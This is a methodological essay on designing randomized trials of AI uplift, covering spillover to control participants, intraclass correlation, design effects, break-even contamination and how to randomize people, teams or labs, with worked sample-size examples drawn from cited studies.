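In experiments reported in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues found that parents were more interested in AI learning tools for their teenagers when more other teenagers used them, and that social forces raised parents' willingness to pay by more than 60 percent. In an uplift study, similar pressure could lead participants in the AI group to rely on the model more and tempt control participants to use AI against the rules.

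Balmori, Cristia and Talamas Marcos (2026), in *AI Adoption Spillovers*, registered a more direct test at four technical high schools in Mexico. They planned to assign seats at random during computer-based tests and record every screen, to find out whether sitting behind more classmates makes students more likely to use AI. The main analysis covers the two schools that encourage AI use, with at most 304 observations. They calculate that the experiment can detect only moderate to large effects, such as a rise of about 15 percentage points from a base of 30 percent. The registration, last updated in June 2026, contains no results.

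The best figures on how advice about AI spreads within an experiment come from *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026). Before the final exam in an econometrics course at a Chilean university, Gallegos emailed about half of the students, chosen at random, advice on using a course chatbot as a tutor. University rules did not allow withholding the chatbot, so the experiment tested the effect of the advice rather than of access. The analysis covers 289 students across seven sections. The emails raised exam grades by 0.22 standard deviations. In the control arm, 17 percent of students reported that someone had shared the advice with them, and another 17 percent said they had received the emails themselves. In the treatment arm, 19 percent said they had received the advice and passed it on.

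These answers allow a rough estimate of how much sharing diluted the effect. In the treated arm, 86 percent of students reported receiving the emails, compared with 17 percent in the control arm, a gap of 69 points. Including students who got the advice from others raises the figures to 92 and 34 percent and narrows the gap to 58 points. If advice from a classmate works as well as the emails, sharing reduced the estimated effect by about 16 percent. The true reduction could be smaller because a forwarded tip may omit the detailed prompts in the emails. The estimate also relies on what students remembered and chose to report. Gallegos therefore presents the results as the effect of offering advice in a setting where it can spread, not as the effect on an isolated student.

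An earlier experiment in the same course shows that other sources can outweigh peer influence. Gallegos emailed a third of the students to encourage them to use the chatbot, keeping the share low to limit the spread to the others. Among control students, 8 percent first heard of it from a classmate, while 52 percent found it on the course platform.

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, come closest to measuring peer effects on work itself. They randomly gave about half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email, meetings and documents. They split the workers by whether the share of their close coworkers with access was above or below the median of 11.9 percent. Access saved 1.43 hours of email a week for workers above the median and 1.16 hours for those below it. It shortened the time to complete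 jointly written documents by 54 hours in the first group and 18 hours in the second. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

This result is weak evidence that spillover is small. Even in the group above the median, only 37 percent of coworkers had access on average, and Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that their design may not detect team-level effects. Coworkers' access was also not random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. More fundamentally, the split shows only whether coworkers' access changes the benefit of having one's own. If a colleague's Copilot saved everyone on the team an hour, whether or not they had a licence, the difference between the arms would stay the same and the analysis would not detect the saving.

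Observational studies face the same problem. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares researchers who write with AI to those who do not, and notes that the comparison may understate the effect if AI users pass on the benefits to coauthors in the comparison group. The paper repeats the analysis without comparison authors who had an AI-using coauthor and finds no sign that spillover produced the findings, but this check does not measure how large the spillover was.

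No published study of biological or cyber misuse has measured how one participant's AI access changes another's result. Hong and colleagues had their novices work independently, and the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described spillover as a risk but did not estimate its size. Figures from offices and classrooms are a poor substitute, because a working protocol may be much easier to copy, and much more useful, than a way of handling email. Until someone measures *s* in a misuse study, a reviewer can check whether the conclusion holds for several plausible values. An estimated uplift of 10 points would mean a true uplift of about 12 points if *s* were 0.16, as in the rough calculation for the Chilean course, and 20 points if *s* were 0.5.

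## How similarity within teams raises the number of people needed

Researchers can keep much of the spillover within teams out of their comparison by giving AI to all members of a team or to none. This design requires more people because teammates' results resemble each other. How many more depends on how similar the results are and on how many people share a team, laboratory or course.

### Measuring the resemblance

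Results vary between people for two reasons: some clusters do better than others, and people within the same cluster differ. Let σ_b² be the variance between clusters and σ_w² the variance within them. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* gives the standard definition of the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The ICC (ρ) is the share of total variance that lies between clusters. When ρ is 0, people's results are no closer to their teammates' than to those of people on other teams, and when ρ is 1, all members of a team have the same result.

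Values in between are easier to judge with a pass-or-fail task. Suppose that 18.8 percent of people succeed without AI:

| ρ | Standard deviation of teams' underlying success rates | Chance that a person succeeds if a given teammate did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 19% |
| 0.05 | 9 points | 23% |
| 0.2 | 17 points | 35% |
| 0.5 | 28 points | 59% |

The last column is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall success rate. A planner with no data could ask an experienced instructor how likely a second team member is to succeed if the first has, then solve the formula for ρ.

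### From the ICC to the design effect

Consider the average result of a cluster with *m* members. Differences between clusters shift all members together, so they affect the average in full, whereas individual differences partly cancel out. The variance of the average is therefore σ_b² + σ_w²/*m*. Writing σ² for the total variance, σ_b² equals ρσ² and σ_w² equals (1 − ρ)σ², which gives

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*m* = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

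If the outcomes of *m* people were independent, their average would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Similarity within a cluster multiplies that variance by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Researchers must multiply the sample by the same factor to get the precision they would have with independent people. The effective sample size is the actual number of people divided by the design effect. With *k* clusters of *m* people in an arm, it is *km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

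Leaving out this correction can also make results look more certain than they are. Fu, Samii and Wang (2026), in *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments*, simulated 80 people in groups of four who influenced one another. Ninety-five percent confidence intervals computed as if everyone were independent contained the true effect only 83 percent of the time when the groups were random, and 75 percent of the time when similar people had formed the groups beforehand.

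The formula needs a change when clusters differ in size, because large clusters waste more information than small ones save. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give this version:

design effect = 1 + [(1 + CV²)*m̄* − 1]ρ

Here *m̄* is the average cluster size and CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by that average. Rutterford and colleagues recommend allowing for unequal sizes when CV exceeds 0.23. For labs that average 19 people with a standard deviation of 9.5, CV is 0.5, and at ρ = 0.05 the design effect rises from 1.9 to about 2.1. Rutterford and colleagues add that the formula overstates the number of people needed for most analyses of individual results.

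If only one arm works in teams, as in a comparison of individuals with AI to teams without it, the design effect applies only to the team arm. According to *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design*, plausible variation in team size rarely reduces such a study's efficiency by more than 10 percent.

### A sample-size plan for teams and labs

Hong and colleagues planned their trial of lone novices to detect a rise in success from 18.8 to 40.4 percent. They chose a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, which looks only for a benefit and would wrongly report one at most 5 times in 100 if AI made no difference. They wanted 90 percent power, meaning a 90 percent chance of detecting a true rise of that size. This takes about 75 independent people per arm. If the same people worked in teams or labs, and each still had an individual result, the numbers would be:

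| Cluster | ρ | Design effect | Clusters per arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team of 3 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 28 | 84 |
| Team of 3 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 35 | 105 |
| Team of 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 50 | 150 |
| Lab of 19 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 8 | 152 |
| Lab of 19 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 19 | 361 |

For example, teams of three at ρ = 0.2 require 75 × 1.4 = 105 people, or 35 teams. An ICC of 0.05 in labs of 19 raises the number of people needed about as much as an ICC of 0.5 in teams of three. A planner who reads that ICCs in some field are "small" still has to multiply them by the cluster size before deciding that they don't matter.

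These figures rest on a normal approximation that underestimates the number of clusters needed when there are few of them. Rutterford and colleagues relay a simple correction of adding one cluster per arm, so the plan with 8 labs per arm would need 9. They also suggest including one or two spare clusters per arm if whole clusters might drop out.

A wrong guess about the success rate can leave a trial shorter of participants than a wrong guess about ρ. In the actual trial, only 6.6 percent of control participants completed the core tasks. Detecting a doubling from that level would take about 350 independent people per arm, or 163 teams of three rather than 35 at ρ = 0.2. A stricter significance level also raises the number needed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a level of 0.005 for novel causal claims. With a two-sided test at that level,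 the original plan would need about 147 independent people per arm, or 69 teams.

### Why adding people to the same labs stops helping

Suppose that only four labs per arm agree to take part, and the researchers try to make up for it by recruiting more people in each. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for the effective sample size by *m* gives

effective sample size = *k* / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*].

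As *m* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but ρ stays the same, so *k* clusters never carry more information than *k*/ρ independent people. For four labs, that limit is 80 people at ρ = 0.05 and 20 at ρ = 0.2.

Getting close to the ceiling is expensive. At ρ = 0.05, four labs of 19 are worth 40 independent people, and four labs of 100 are worth 67. To match 75 independent people, each lab would have to supply about 285, or 1,140 people per arm. A fifth lab would cut this to 57 people per lab, or 285 in all. The last column of the next table replaces the normal approximation with the *t* distribution, which allows for the extra uncertainty of having few labs:

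| Labs per arm (ρ = 0.05) | People per lab, normal approximation | People per lab, allowing for few labs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 285 | Impossible |
| 5 | 57 | More than 200 |
| 6 | 32 | About 55 |
| 8 | 17 | About 22 |
| 10 | 12 | About 14 |

With four labs per arm, the corrected calculation requires the equivalent of about 100 independent people, which is above the ceiling of 80. A reviewer of a plan with four labs per arm and hundreds of people in each should therefore ask for more labs.

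Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, give a quick first check that a trial has enough clusters. The number of clusters per arm must exceed the number of independent people needed per arm multiplied by the ICC (ρ). They apply this to a planned trial of support workers who help new mothers breastfeed. The region had 40 teams of midwives, so each arm could have 20. Detecting a rise in breastfeeding from 40 to 50 percent with 80 percent power would take 385 independent women per arm, and similar trials had ICCs between 0.005 and 0.07. With an ICC of 0.005, 22 women per team were enough. With an ICC of 0.07, each arm would need at least 27 teams (385 × 0.07 = 26.95), so 20 teams could not reach 80 percent power however many women each team recruited. The smallest rise the trial could detect at that ICC was about 12 percentage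 points.

In the uplift plan, the same check at ρ = 0.2 gives 75 × 0.2 = 15, so the researchers need at least 16 labs per arm. With only four labs per arm, the minimum detectable effect would be about 43 percentage points, twice the planned 21.6, no matter how many people they recruited in each lab. Such a trial could find no significant uplift even if the model raised success from 19 to 50 percent.

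Money can settle the balance between labs and people. Rutterford and colleagues give the cluster size that yields the most precision for a fixed budget as

*m* = √[(cost per cluster / cost per person) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If signing up a lab costs 20 times as much as adding a participant, the best number of participants per lab is about 19 at ρ = 0.05 and 9 at ρ = 0.2.

Large AI trials run into the same limit. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) enrolled 7,200 students but randomized the 55 classes. Individual students' exam scores gave an estimated gain of 0.32 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.13. A simple comparison of 7,200 independent students would have a standard error of about 0.02. Not all of the difference comes from clustering, since the exam analysis excluded some classes and compared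 each class with its own earlier terms. But when they reduced each class to a single figure, the standard error was 0.12, so analyzing thousands of separate scores added no precision.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomized 103 clinical officers in Kenya, who treated 9,691 patients. With about 94 patients per officer, even an ICC of 0.01 would give a design effect of 1.93 and cut the effective sample to roughly 5,000 patients.

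### When a team hands in one result

The design effect assumes that each team member has an individual result. If a team hands in one plan, one protocol or one piece of code, it supplies one observation however many people worked on it. The planned 75 per arm then means 75 teams, or 225 people in teams of three. The formula gives the same number, since the design effect at ρ = 1 is *m*. Copying the joint score into three rows of a spreadsheet adds no information. Having more judges score the same work makes the score more reliable but doesn't add observations.

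Some studies measure both individual and group outcomes. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) studied groups of three. Its analysis of individual outcomes, such as satisfaction, includes a term for the group, while its analysis of discussion quality uses one observation per group. If the main result will be a group outcome, the study needs enough teams for that outcome.

*Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how many participants such designs need. The study assigned 444 people to 148 teams of three for a product-design task, then divided the teams among five schedules of access to a language model, with about 30 teams per schedule. A comparison of two groups of 30 teams has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for a social experiment. Counting the 90 people per schedule instead of the 30 teams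 would wrongly put that figure at 0.42. The study found a difference of 0.62 between teams that had the model while searching for ideas and teams that had it while choosing among them, but statistically significant differences in studies with limited power tend to be overestimates.

The estimate of 75 teams also assumes that teams succeed at the planned rates, which came from people working alone. Suppose instead that each member succeeds independently at those rates. If one success is enough for the team to pass, team success rises from 46 to 79 percent, and the study needs about 37 teams per arm. If all three members must succeed, team success rises from 0.7 to 6.6 percent, and the study needs about 170 teams per arm.

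### Where to find a plausible ICC

Many ICCs have been published in health care and education. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, calculated 112 of them from 73 practices. The median was 0.0185, and half lay between 0.006 and 0.037, but the value depended heavily on the outcome. It was 0.288 for whether a patient had had a recent creatinine measurement, a routine blood test that a practice may order for everyone, and below 0.001 for some complications and aspects of quality of life. By analogy, an uplift study should expect a higher ICC for whether people follow a procedure their lab has adopted than for how steadily each person handles a pipette.

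Values for education are somewhat higher. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives typical values of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most ICCs between 0 and 0.20. These figures are a reasonable guide for labs and courses in which people mostly work alone, but they are probably too low for teams that collaborate, because teammates share plans and mistakes, whereas patients of one practice rarely influence each other's blood tests.

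Fu and colleagues distinguish two sources of resemblance within teams. People who choose each other, or whom an employer has already put together, tend to be alike before the study begins, and interacting then makes them more alike. Forming teams at random removes the first source but not the second. Fu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which strangers, randomly placed in groups of five, discussed how to redistribute income. Among women in mixed groups, the ICC was 0.18 to 0.27 for how often they raised issues such as caring for children, and 0.31 to 0.39 for how long they spoke. These values are ten or more times the median in the diabetes practices, but speaking time in a discussion is an unusually social outcome, so a laboratory result could well have a lower ICC.

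Even an AI experiment with nearly a hundred small groups can give only a rough estimate of the ICC. In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), 224 students wrote individual film plots before and after a ten-minute text chat in groups of three. In 67 of the 97 groups, one of the three members was an AI posing as a student. An ICC estimated from these groups would have a standard error of about 0.08, so an estimate of 0.1 would be compatible with anything from zero to about 0.25. A short chat between strangers is also weak evidence about teams that share a bench for weeks.

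AI access may itself change the ICC. If one member asks the model and everyone uses the answer, the whole team's results improve or worsen together. In one of Fu and colleagues' simulations, members of randomly formed groups influenced one another only through the treatment, and the ICC was about 0.34 in the treated arm and zero in the control arm. A planner can use a different value for each arm. With ρ = 0.05 in the control arm and 0.5 in the AI arm, the worked plan needs about 42 teams of three per arm. Researchers should also estimate the ICC within each arm, because pooling the arms counts the effect of AI as a difference between teams.

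A pilot seems the obvious way to fill the gap, but a small one is nearly useless for this purpose. From a result in Fu and colleagues' paper, the standard error of an estimated ICC is about

√[2 / (*G* × *m* × (*m* − 1))]

for *G* groups of *m* people when the true value is zero, and it is somewhat larger for moderate positive values. For a dozen teams of three this is 0.17. A pilot estimate of 0.2 would then be compatible with no resemblance at all, which calls for 25 teams per arm, and with an ICC of 0.5, which calls for 50. Getting the standard error down to 0.05 would take about 133 teams, more than the main trial needs. A pilot is still worth running to find out whether the task is far too hard or too easy.

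Planners can instead include their uncertainty about the ICC in the sample size calculation. Rutterford and colleagues describe methods that start from a range of plausible ICCs and work out the resulting range of power, which usually leads to a larger sample than a single best guess. They also describe re-estimating the ICC partway through a long trial and adjusting recruitment, but nobody has established how early such an estimate is stable enough to use. On present evidence, 0.2 to 0.5 is a sensible range for teams that work closely together, and 0.05 to 0.2 for labs and courses whose members work separately. If the budget covers only the sample needed at the low end of the range, the protocol should state the study's power at the high end.

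### Getting more information from each team

**Baseline measures.** If researchers test people before giving anyone AI, they can adjust for some of the differences that already existed. Let *r* be the correlation between a team's average at baseline and its average at the end. Adjusting the final averages for the baseline ones multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*². In the plan with 35 teams of three per arm, *r* = 0.5 reduces the requirement to 27 teams per arm, and *r* = 0.7 to 18. For the 19 labs at ρ = 0.2, *r* = 0.7 reduces it to 10 labs. Unlike recruiting more people per lab, a good baseline measure also raises the ceiling, because it explains part of the variation between labs.

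How much adjusting for baseline scores changes the required sample depends on the method. Subtracting the baseline score from the final one multiplies the required sample by 2(1 − *r*), which does not change the requirement at *r* = 0.5 and raises it by 40 percent at *r* = 0.3.

In misuse studies, it is hard to find a baseline measure that predicts the outcome. Nearly all novices who have never grown cells would fail the real task beforehand, so researchers need a related measure, such as a reasoning test or a short exercise in following a protocol. In Hong and colleagues' trial, a test of nonverbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture among control participants. A baseline measure probably can't reach a correlation of 0.7 with a pass-or-fail outcome.

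**Repeated measures.** A team that completes several comparable tasks provides more information than a team that completes one, but its results are correlated. If the correlation between tasks is *c*, the average over *t* tasks has a variance of [1 + (*t* − 1)*c*]/*t* times that of a single task. With four tasks and *c* = 0.5, the factor is 0.625, so a design that needs 75 teams completing one task each would need 47 teams completing four each. Adding more tasks cannot reduce the number of teams by a fraction greater than 1 − *c*, which is half in this case. The reduction applies when the outcome is average performance on a task, not completion of a whole chain of tasks.

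*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulates software teams over 52 weeks as most of them adopt AI, and shows that the number of teams needed depends on the effect being tested. Twelve teams were enough to detect the effect on how often teams released software, with at least 98 percent power. Detecting the effect on the share of changes that caused failures, about 4 percentage points, took 48 teams for 89 percent power. Even 192 teams gave only 61 percent power to test whether AI helped more capable teams differently. The simulation assumes perfect measurement, so real studies would need more teams. An uplift study comparing AI's effect on novice and expert teams would probably need a similarly large increase in the number of teams.

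**Graded outcomes.** Pass-or-fail scoring gives the same result to a team that failed at the last step and a team that never started. Rutterford and colleagues give a formula for ordered grades in which the required sample is proportional to 1/(1 − Σ*π*ᵢ³), where *π*ᵢ is the average share of people in grade *i* across the two arms. The formula assumes that AI multiplies the odds of reaching each higher grade by the same factor. In the worked plan, the term 1 − Σ*π*ᵢ³ is 1 − (0.296³ + 0.704³) = 0.625 for pass or fail and 0.96 for five equally common grades. Grading therefore reduces the required sample to 0.625/0.96, or about 65 percent, of the pass-or-fail sample. At ρ = 0.2, that means 23 teams of three per arm instead of 35.

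Grading reduces the number of people needed much more when hardly anyone passes. At the overall pass rate of about 6 percent in Hong and colleagues' trial, a study using five equally common grades would need less than a fifth as many people as one using a pass-or-fail outcome to detect the same odds ratio. The trial's pass-or-fail result showed no benefit from AI, but the AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps monitored. The exception was the final step of the cloning task, so the assumption of an equal effect at every grade may fail at completion, where it matters most. A model that helps more novices get halfway, but doesn't help more of them finish, produces uplift on the graded scale but perhaps not in the ability to cause harm. Researchers who use grades to reduce the number of teams should therefore report completion separately, with an interval wide enough to reflect how few teams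 completed the task.

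## Choosing whether to randomize people, teams or whole labs

The choice depends partly on the estimand. If researchers want to know what a team can do when everyone in it has AI, they should randomize whole teams. If they tossed a coin for each person instead, on average three-quarters of three-person teams would be mixed, with AI for some members but not others. If the threat is a lone novice, they can have people work alone, as Hong and colleagues did, and randomize individuals.

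The choice is harder when individuals share a team, lab or course but have separate results. Randomizing individuals lets AI help reach the control arm, which shrinks the estimated effect, but randomizing clusters requires more participants. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, advise researchers to randomize clusters only when necessary, and at the lowest workable level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for a unit of randomization that matches how participants affect one another, which may mean randomizing at a higher level.

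### The break-even leak

The number of people a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it has to detect. If a fraction *s* of the uplift Δ leaks to control participants, the difference between the arms shrinks to (1 − *s*)Δ, so individual randomization needs 1/(1 − *s*)² times as many people as it would without the leak. Cluster randomization stops the leak but multiplies the sample by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Clustering therefore takes fewer people when

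1/(1 − *s*)² > 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which is the same as *s* > 1 − 1/√[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues (2021), in *Contamination*, derive this rule and extend it to other designs. In one of these, researchers randomize people separately within each cluster, so that every team or lab contributes to both arms. Differences between clusters then cancel out, the required sample falls by a factor of 1 − ρ, and the break-even leak rises:

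| Cluster | ρ | Design effect | Break-even *s*, randomizing people regardless of cluster | Break-even *s*, randomizing people within each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team of 3 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Team of 3 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Team of 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Lab of 19 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Lab of 19 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Hemming and colleagues write that this kind of stratification slightly lowers the tolerable leak, but their formula implies the opposite. For small teams, the last column makes individual randomization look better than it is. Splitting every team between the arms gives each control participant a teammate with AI, which probably increases *s*. With a separate coin toss for each person, a quarter of the control participants in teams of three would have no such teammate.

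The plan from the previous section needs 75 independent people per arm. A leak of 0.3 raises this to about 153 under individual randomization. Randomizing teams of three at ρ = 0.2 requires 105, so teams are the better choice. Randomizing labs of 19 at the same ICC requires 361, so there it would be better to randomize people and accept the leak.

A planner can roughly estimate *s* by multiplying the share of control participants whom AI help reaches by the fraction of the benefit they get from it. If half of them get 40 percent of the benefit, *s* is 0.2. For teams of three, that is high enough to favour clustering at ρ = 0.2 but not at ρ = 0.5. Close collaboration tends to raise both *s* and the ICC, so a planner can't choose between the designs just from knowing that a team is close-knit.

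The rule is an approximation for continuous outcomes and many clusters. With only a handful of labs, clustering reduces precision more than the design effect implies. The rule also assumes that both designs measure the same effect, which is not true if AI users help one another. In the earlier three-person example, a sole AI user gained 20 points, and a member of a team where everyone had AI gained 26. Randomizing teams would estimate the 26-point gain, however many people took part.

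### Torgerson's argument against clustering

Medical researchers often randomize clusters because they worry that control patients will learn about the treatment from others. *Contamination in trials* (Torgerson, 2001) argues that researchers should usually randomize a larger number of individuals instead. Torgerson uses "contamination" for any way in which control participants receive the treatment, including through other participants.

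Torgerson's main example is a trial of counselling for adults at high risk of heart disease. With individual randomization, the trial would have needed 1,282 people to have 90 percent power to detect a fall in smoking from 50 to 41 percent. It randomized clusters instead, so it needed 2,000. Torgerson calculated that randomizing 2,000 people individually would have been enough to detect a fall of 7 points. The trial could then still have detected the original 9-point effect if the counselling had reached 20 percent of the control group at full strength, or about 40 percent at half strength.

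Torgerson concluded that clustering reduces the total sample only when contamination exceeds 30 percent. This is the break-even for a design effect of 2, since 1 − 1/√2 is 0.29, and is not a general threshold. For teams of three at ρ = 0.2, the break-even is about half as high. *Promoting smoking cessation and preventing relapse to tobacco use*, the protocol for a feasibility study of support for people who have stayed in smoke-free psychiatric wards, also uses 30 percent. The researchers will consider randomizing wards in the full trial if the programme appears to have changed the smoking behaviour of more than 30 percent of control participants. An uplift study that used this threshold could keep randomizing people even when randomizing teams would require a much smaller sample.

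Later work mostly supports Torgerson on statistical power. In simulations for *Contamination in trials of educational interventions*, individually randomized trials were usually more powerful than cluster trials, even with contamination. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that about one in eight control participants in mental health trials typically received the active treatment. Even if they got its full benefit, *s* would be about 0.125, just under the break-even for teams of three at ρ = 0.2. *Addressing treatment contamination in the design and analysis of trials* (Magill, Ismail and colleagues, 2015) predicted that cluster randomization would do better only with high contamination, modest ICCs and small clusters. Teams of three are small, and AI help may spread to controls more readily than psychotherapy does, because a control participant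 can copy a protocol in seconds.

The main reply to Torgerson is that a larger sample restores power but leaves the estimate biased. If the true uplift is the planned 21.6 points and *s* is 0.3, the study will estimate about 15 points on average. With 1,000 people per arm, a typical 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 11 to 19 points and exclude the true uplift. Torgerson acknowledges that contamination can make a real effect look too small to matter.

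Hemming and colleagues defend individual randomization because leakage to the control arm biases the estimate downward, so researchers can report it as a lower bound. By contrast, a badly run cluster trial may be wrong in either direction. But a low lower bound does not show that a model is safe, so a study meant to rule out a large uplift should randomize clusters even if *s* is somewhat below the break-even.

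The size of the study also matters if researchers want an accurate estimate and not just a significant result. Mean squared error, the variance plus the square of the bias, is one measure of accuracy. For teams of three at ρ = 0.2, with the planned effect and the same number of people in either design, clustering gives the smaller error once *s* exceeds about 0.22 with 75 people per arm, or about 0.11 with 300. The threshold falls because recruiting more people reduces the variance but not the bias.

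Researchers can also try to correct for leakage by estimating a complier average causal effect, the effect among people who receive the treatment only if assigned to it. This reduced the bias in the simulations of educational trials. But it requires knowing which control participants received help, and conversations at the lab bench aren't recorded.

### Recruiting people before they know their arm

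Torgerson's other objection to cluster trials concerns recruitment. If researchers randomize labs before recruiting people, each person can decide whether to take part knowing which arm the lab is in. *Bias in identifying and recruiting participants in cluster randomised trials* (Eldridge, Kerry and Torgerson, 2009) describes a trial of hip protectors for older people in which 91 percent of those in control clusters agreed to join, compared with 69 percent of those offered the protectors. Studies that recruited this way tended to find a benefit from hip protectors, while individually randomized trials did not. The paper also cites two reviews which found that up to 40 percent of cluster trials in major medical journals may be biased.

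In an uplift study, people may refuse to join because their lab will not get AI. Suppose half the members of each lab have a 30 percent chance of success without AI and the other half have a 10 percent chance. If half of the weaker group in control labs decline, the control success rate rises from 20 to about 23 percent. The uplift then looks about 3 points too small, even though the researchers randomized the labs correctly. If stronger members declined instead, the uplift would look too large.

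The remedy is to enrol everyone, obtain consent and run the baseline tests before randomizing. Researchers can randomize labs in batches, so that those ready early need not wait for the rest. A trial of salt reduction in Ghana randomized villages two at a time, as soon as both had finished recruiting, and another trial randomized medical practices in blocks of ten. Participants in every arm should also get the same information about the study. If people join a lab after it has been randomized, someone who does not know its arm should recruit them, or the researchers can exclude them from the main analysis under a rule set in advance.

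Many uplift studies can enrol a fixed group at the start, so this objection to clustering should carry less weight for them than in medicine, where many patients fall ill only after a trial has begun. But people can still quit once they learn their arm, so researchers should report how many dropped out of each arm, and when.

### Existing teams or randomly formed ones

Researchers who randomize teams can recruit existing teams or enrol individuals and form teams at random. Existing teams are more realistic for most threat models, since people planning something illegal would probably choose collaborators they know and trust. Members of existing teams have already divided up the work and learned each other's strengths. AI might add little to a team that coordinates well, or it might add more because the members can act on its advice without long discussion.

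Forming teams at random makes teammates less alike at the start. If this lowers the ICC in teams of three from 0.5 to 0.2, the running plan needs 35 teams per arm instead of 50. Researchers can also keep all teams the same size and give them the same composition, for example by randomly assigning one trained biologist and two novices to each team. They can make sure nobody belongs to two teams, which is harder when they recruit from a laboratory where people work on several projects.

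Researchers can draw teams at random and then randomize the teams to arms, or they can randomize people to arms and then draw teams at random within each arm. Both procedures give the same possible combinations of teams and arms, with the same probabilities. Teammates influence each other in both cases, so the sample size calculation must treat the team as the cluster. But the second procedure is riskier if people know their arm and can negotiate over whom they join.

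Newly formed teams need time together before the main task, especially in a short study. Otherwise, part of the measured uplift may come from AI helping strangers organise themselves, which could overstate the gain for an established group. A study could include both new and established teams and randomize separately within each type, but comparing uplift between the two would require about four times the sample needed for the main effect, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. For most studies, forming teams at random and giving them a few days of joint practice seems the better compromise, unless the threat model depends on long-standing trust or shared expertise.

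### When teams in one lab affect each other

Randomizing teams stops leakage within teams but not between them. Teams that share a bench, a technician or a supervisor can still pass on AI help or compete for supplies. Randomizing whole labs would prevent most of this, but it requires more people and more labs.

The earlier break-even reasoning also applies to the choice between randomizing teams and randomizing labs. Suppose each lab has six teams of three, and the correlation between people's results is 0.2 for teammates and 0.05 for people on different teams in the same lab. If researchers give AI to half the teams in each lab, differences between labs cancel out, and the required sample is 1 + 2 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.05 = 1.25 times that for independent people. If they randomize labs, the factor is 1 + 2 × 0.2 + 15 × 0.05 = 2.15. Randomizing labs therefore requires fewer people when the leak between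 teams exceeds 1 − √(1.25/2.15), or about 0.24.

In the running plan, randomizing teams within labs would take about 11 labs in total if there were no spillover between teams. Randomizing whole labs would take 18, or about 20 after allowing for the small number of labs. A planner who expects a little spillover and can recruit only a dozen labs will have to randomize teams and report the likely direction of the bias.

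A pilot can test whether randomizing at the lower level is workable. *Set up and assessment of progression criteria for internal pilots* describes this approach in BRIGHT, a school trial of a lesson and text messages to encourage toothbrushing. Randomizing year groups required fewer schools than randomizing whole schools, but a school might give the lesson to the wrong year, or pupils might hear about the text messages from others. The researchers randomized year groups in the pilot and kept the option of switching to whole schools for the main trial. In an uplift study, a pilot with a few labs could show whether teams keep their files and equipment apart, even if it is too small to estimate the uplift or the ICC.

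### Allocating a small number of labs

Random assignment balances the arms on average, but with only a few labs, a single assignment can be badly unbalanced. Suppose four of eight labs have excellent equipment and researchers choose four labs at random for the AI arm. In 34 of the 70 possible assignments, one arm gets at least three of the four well-equipped labs. Large cluster trials can also be unbalanced. Torgerson cites a breast-screening trial with 87 medical practices and about 50,000 women in which the arms still differed in social class.

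Hemming and Taljaard compare several ways of restricting randomization. In stratified randomization, researchers divide the labs into groups, such as well and poorly equipped, and randomize within each group. In pair matching, they pair the most similar labs and randomly assign one lab in each pair to each arm. In minimization, they assign labs one after another, favouring the arm that would leave the totals most even, so this method suits studies in which labs join over time. Constrained randomization requires all the labs at the start, because researchers list the possible assignments, discard those with poor balance and pick one of the rest at random.

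Better balance comes at a price when there are few labs. A randomization test compares the observed difference with the differences that the other possible assignments would have produced, so its smallest possible *p*-value depends on how many assignments the design allows. For eight labs, four in each arm, the figures are:

| Method | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
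| No restriction | 70 | 0.03 |
| Two strata of four labs | 36 | 0.06 |
| Four matched pairs | 16 | 0.13 |

With either restriction, this test could not reach the usual 5 percent significance level, however large the uplift. A matched-pair design needs at least six pairs, or 12 labs, to reach that level. Under constrained randomization, researchers with eight labs would have to keep at least 40 of the 70 possible assignments. They should also check that no two labs always end up in the same arm, which Hemming and Taljaard warn can happen under tight constraints.

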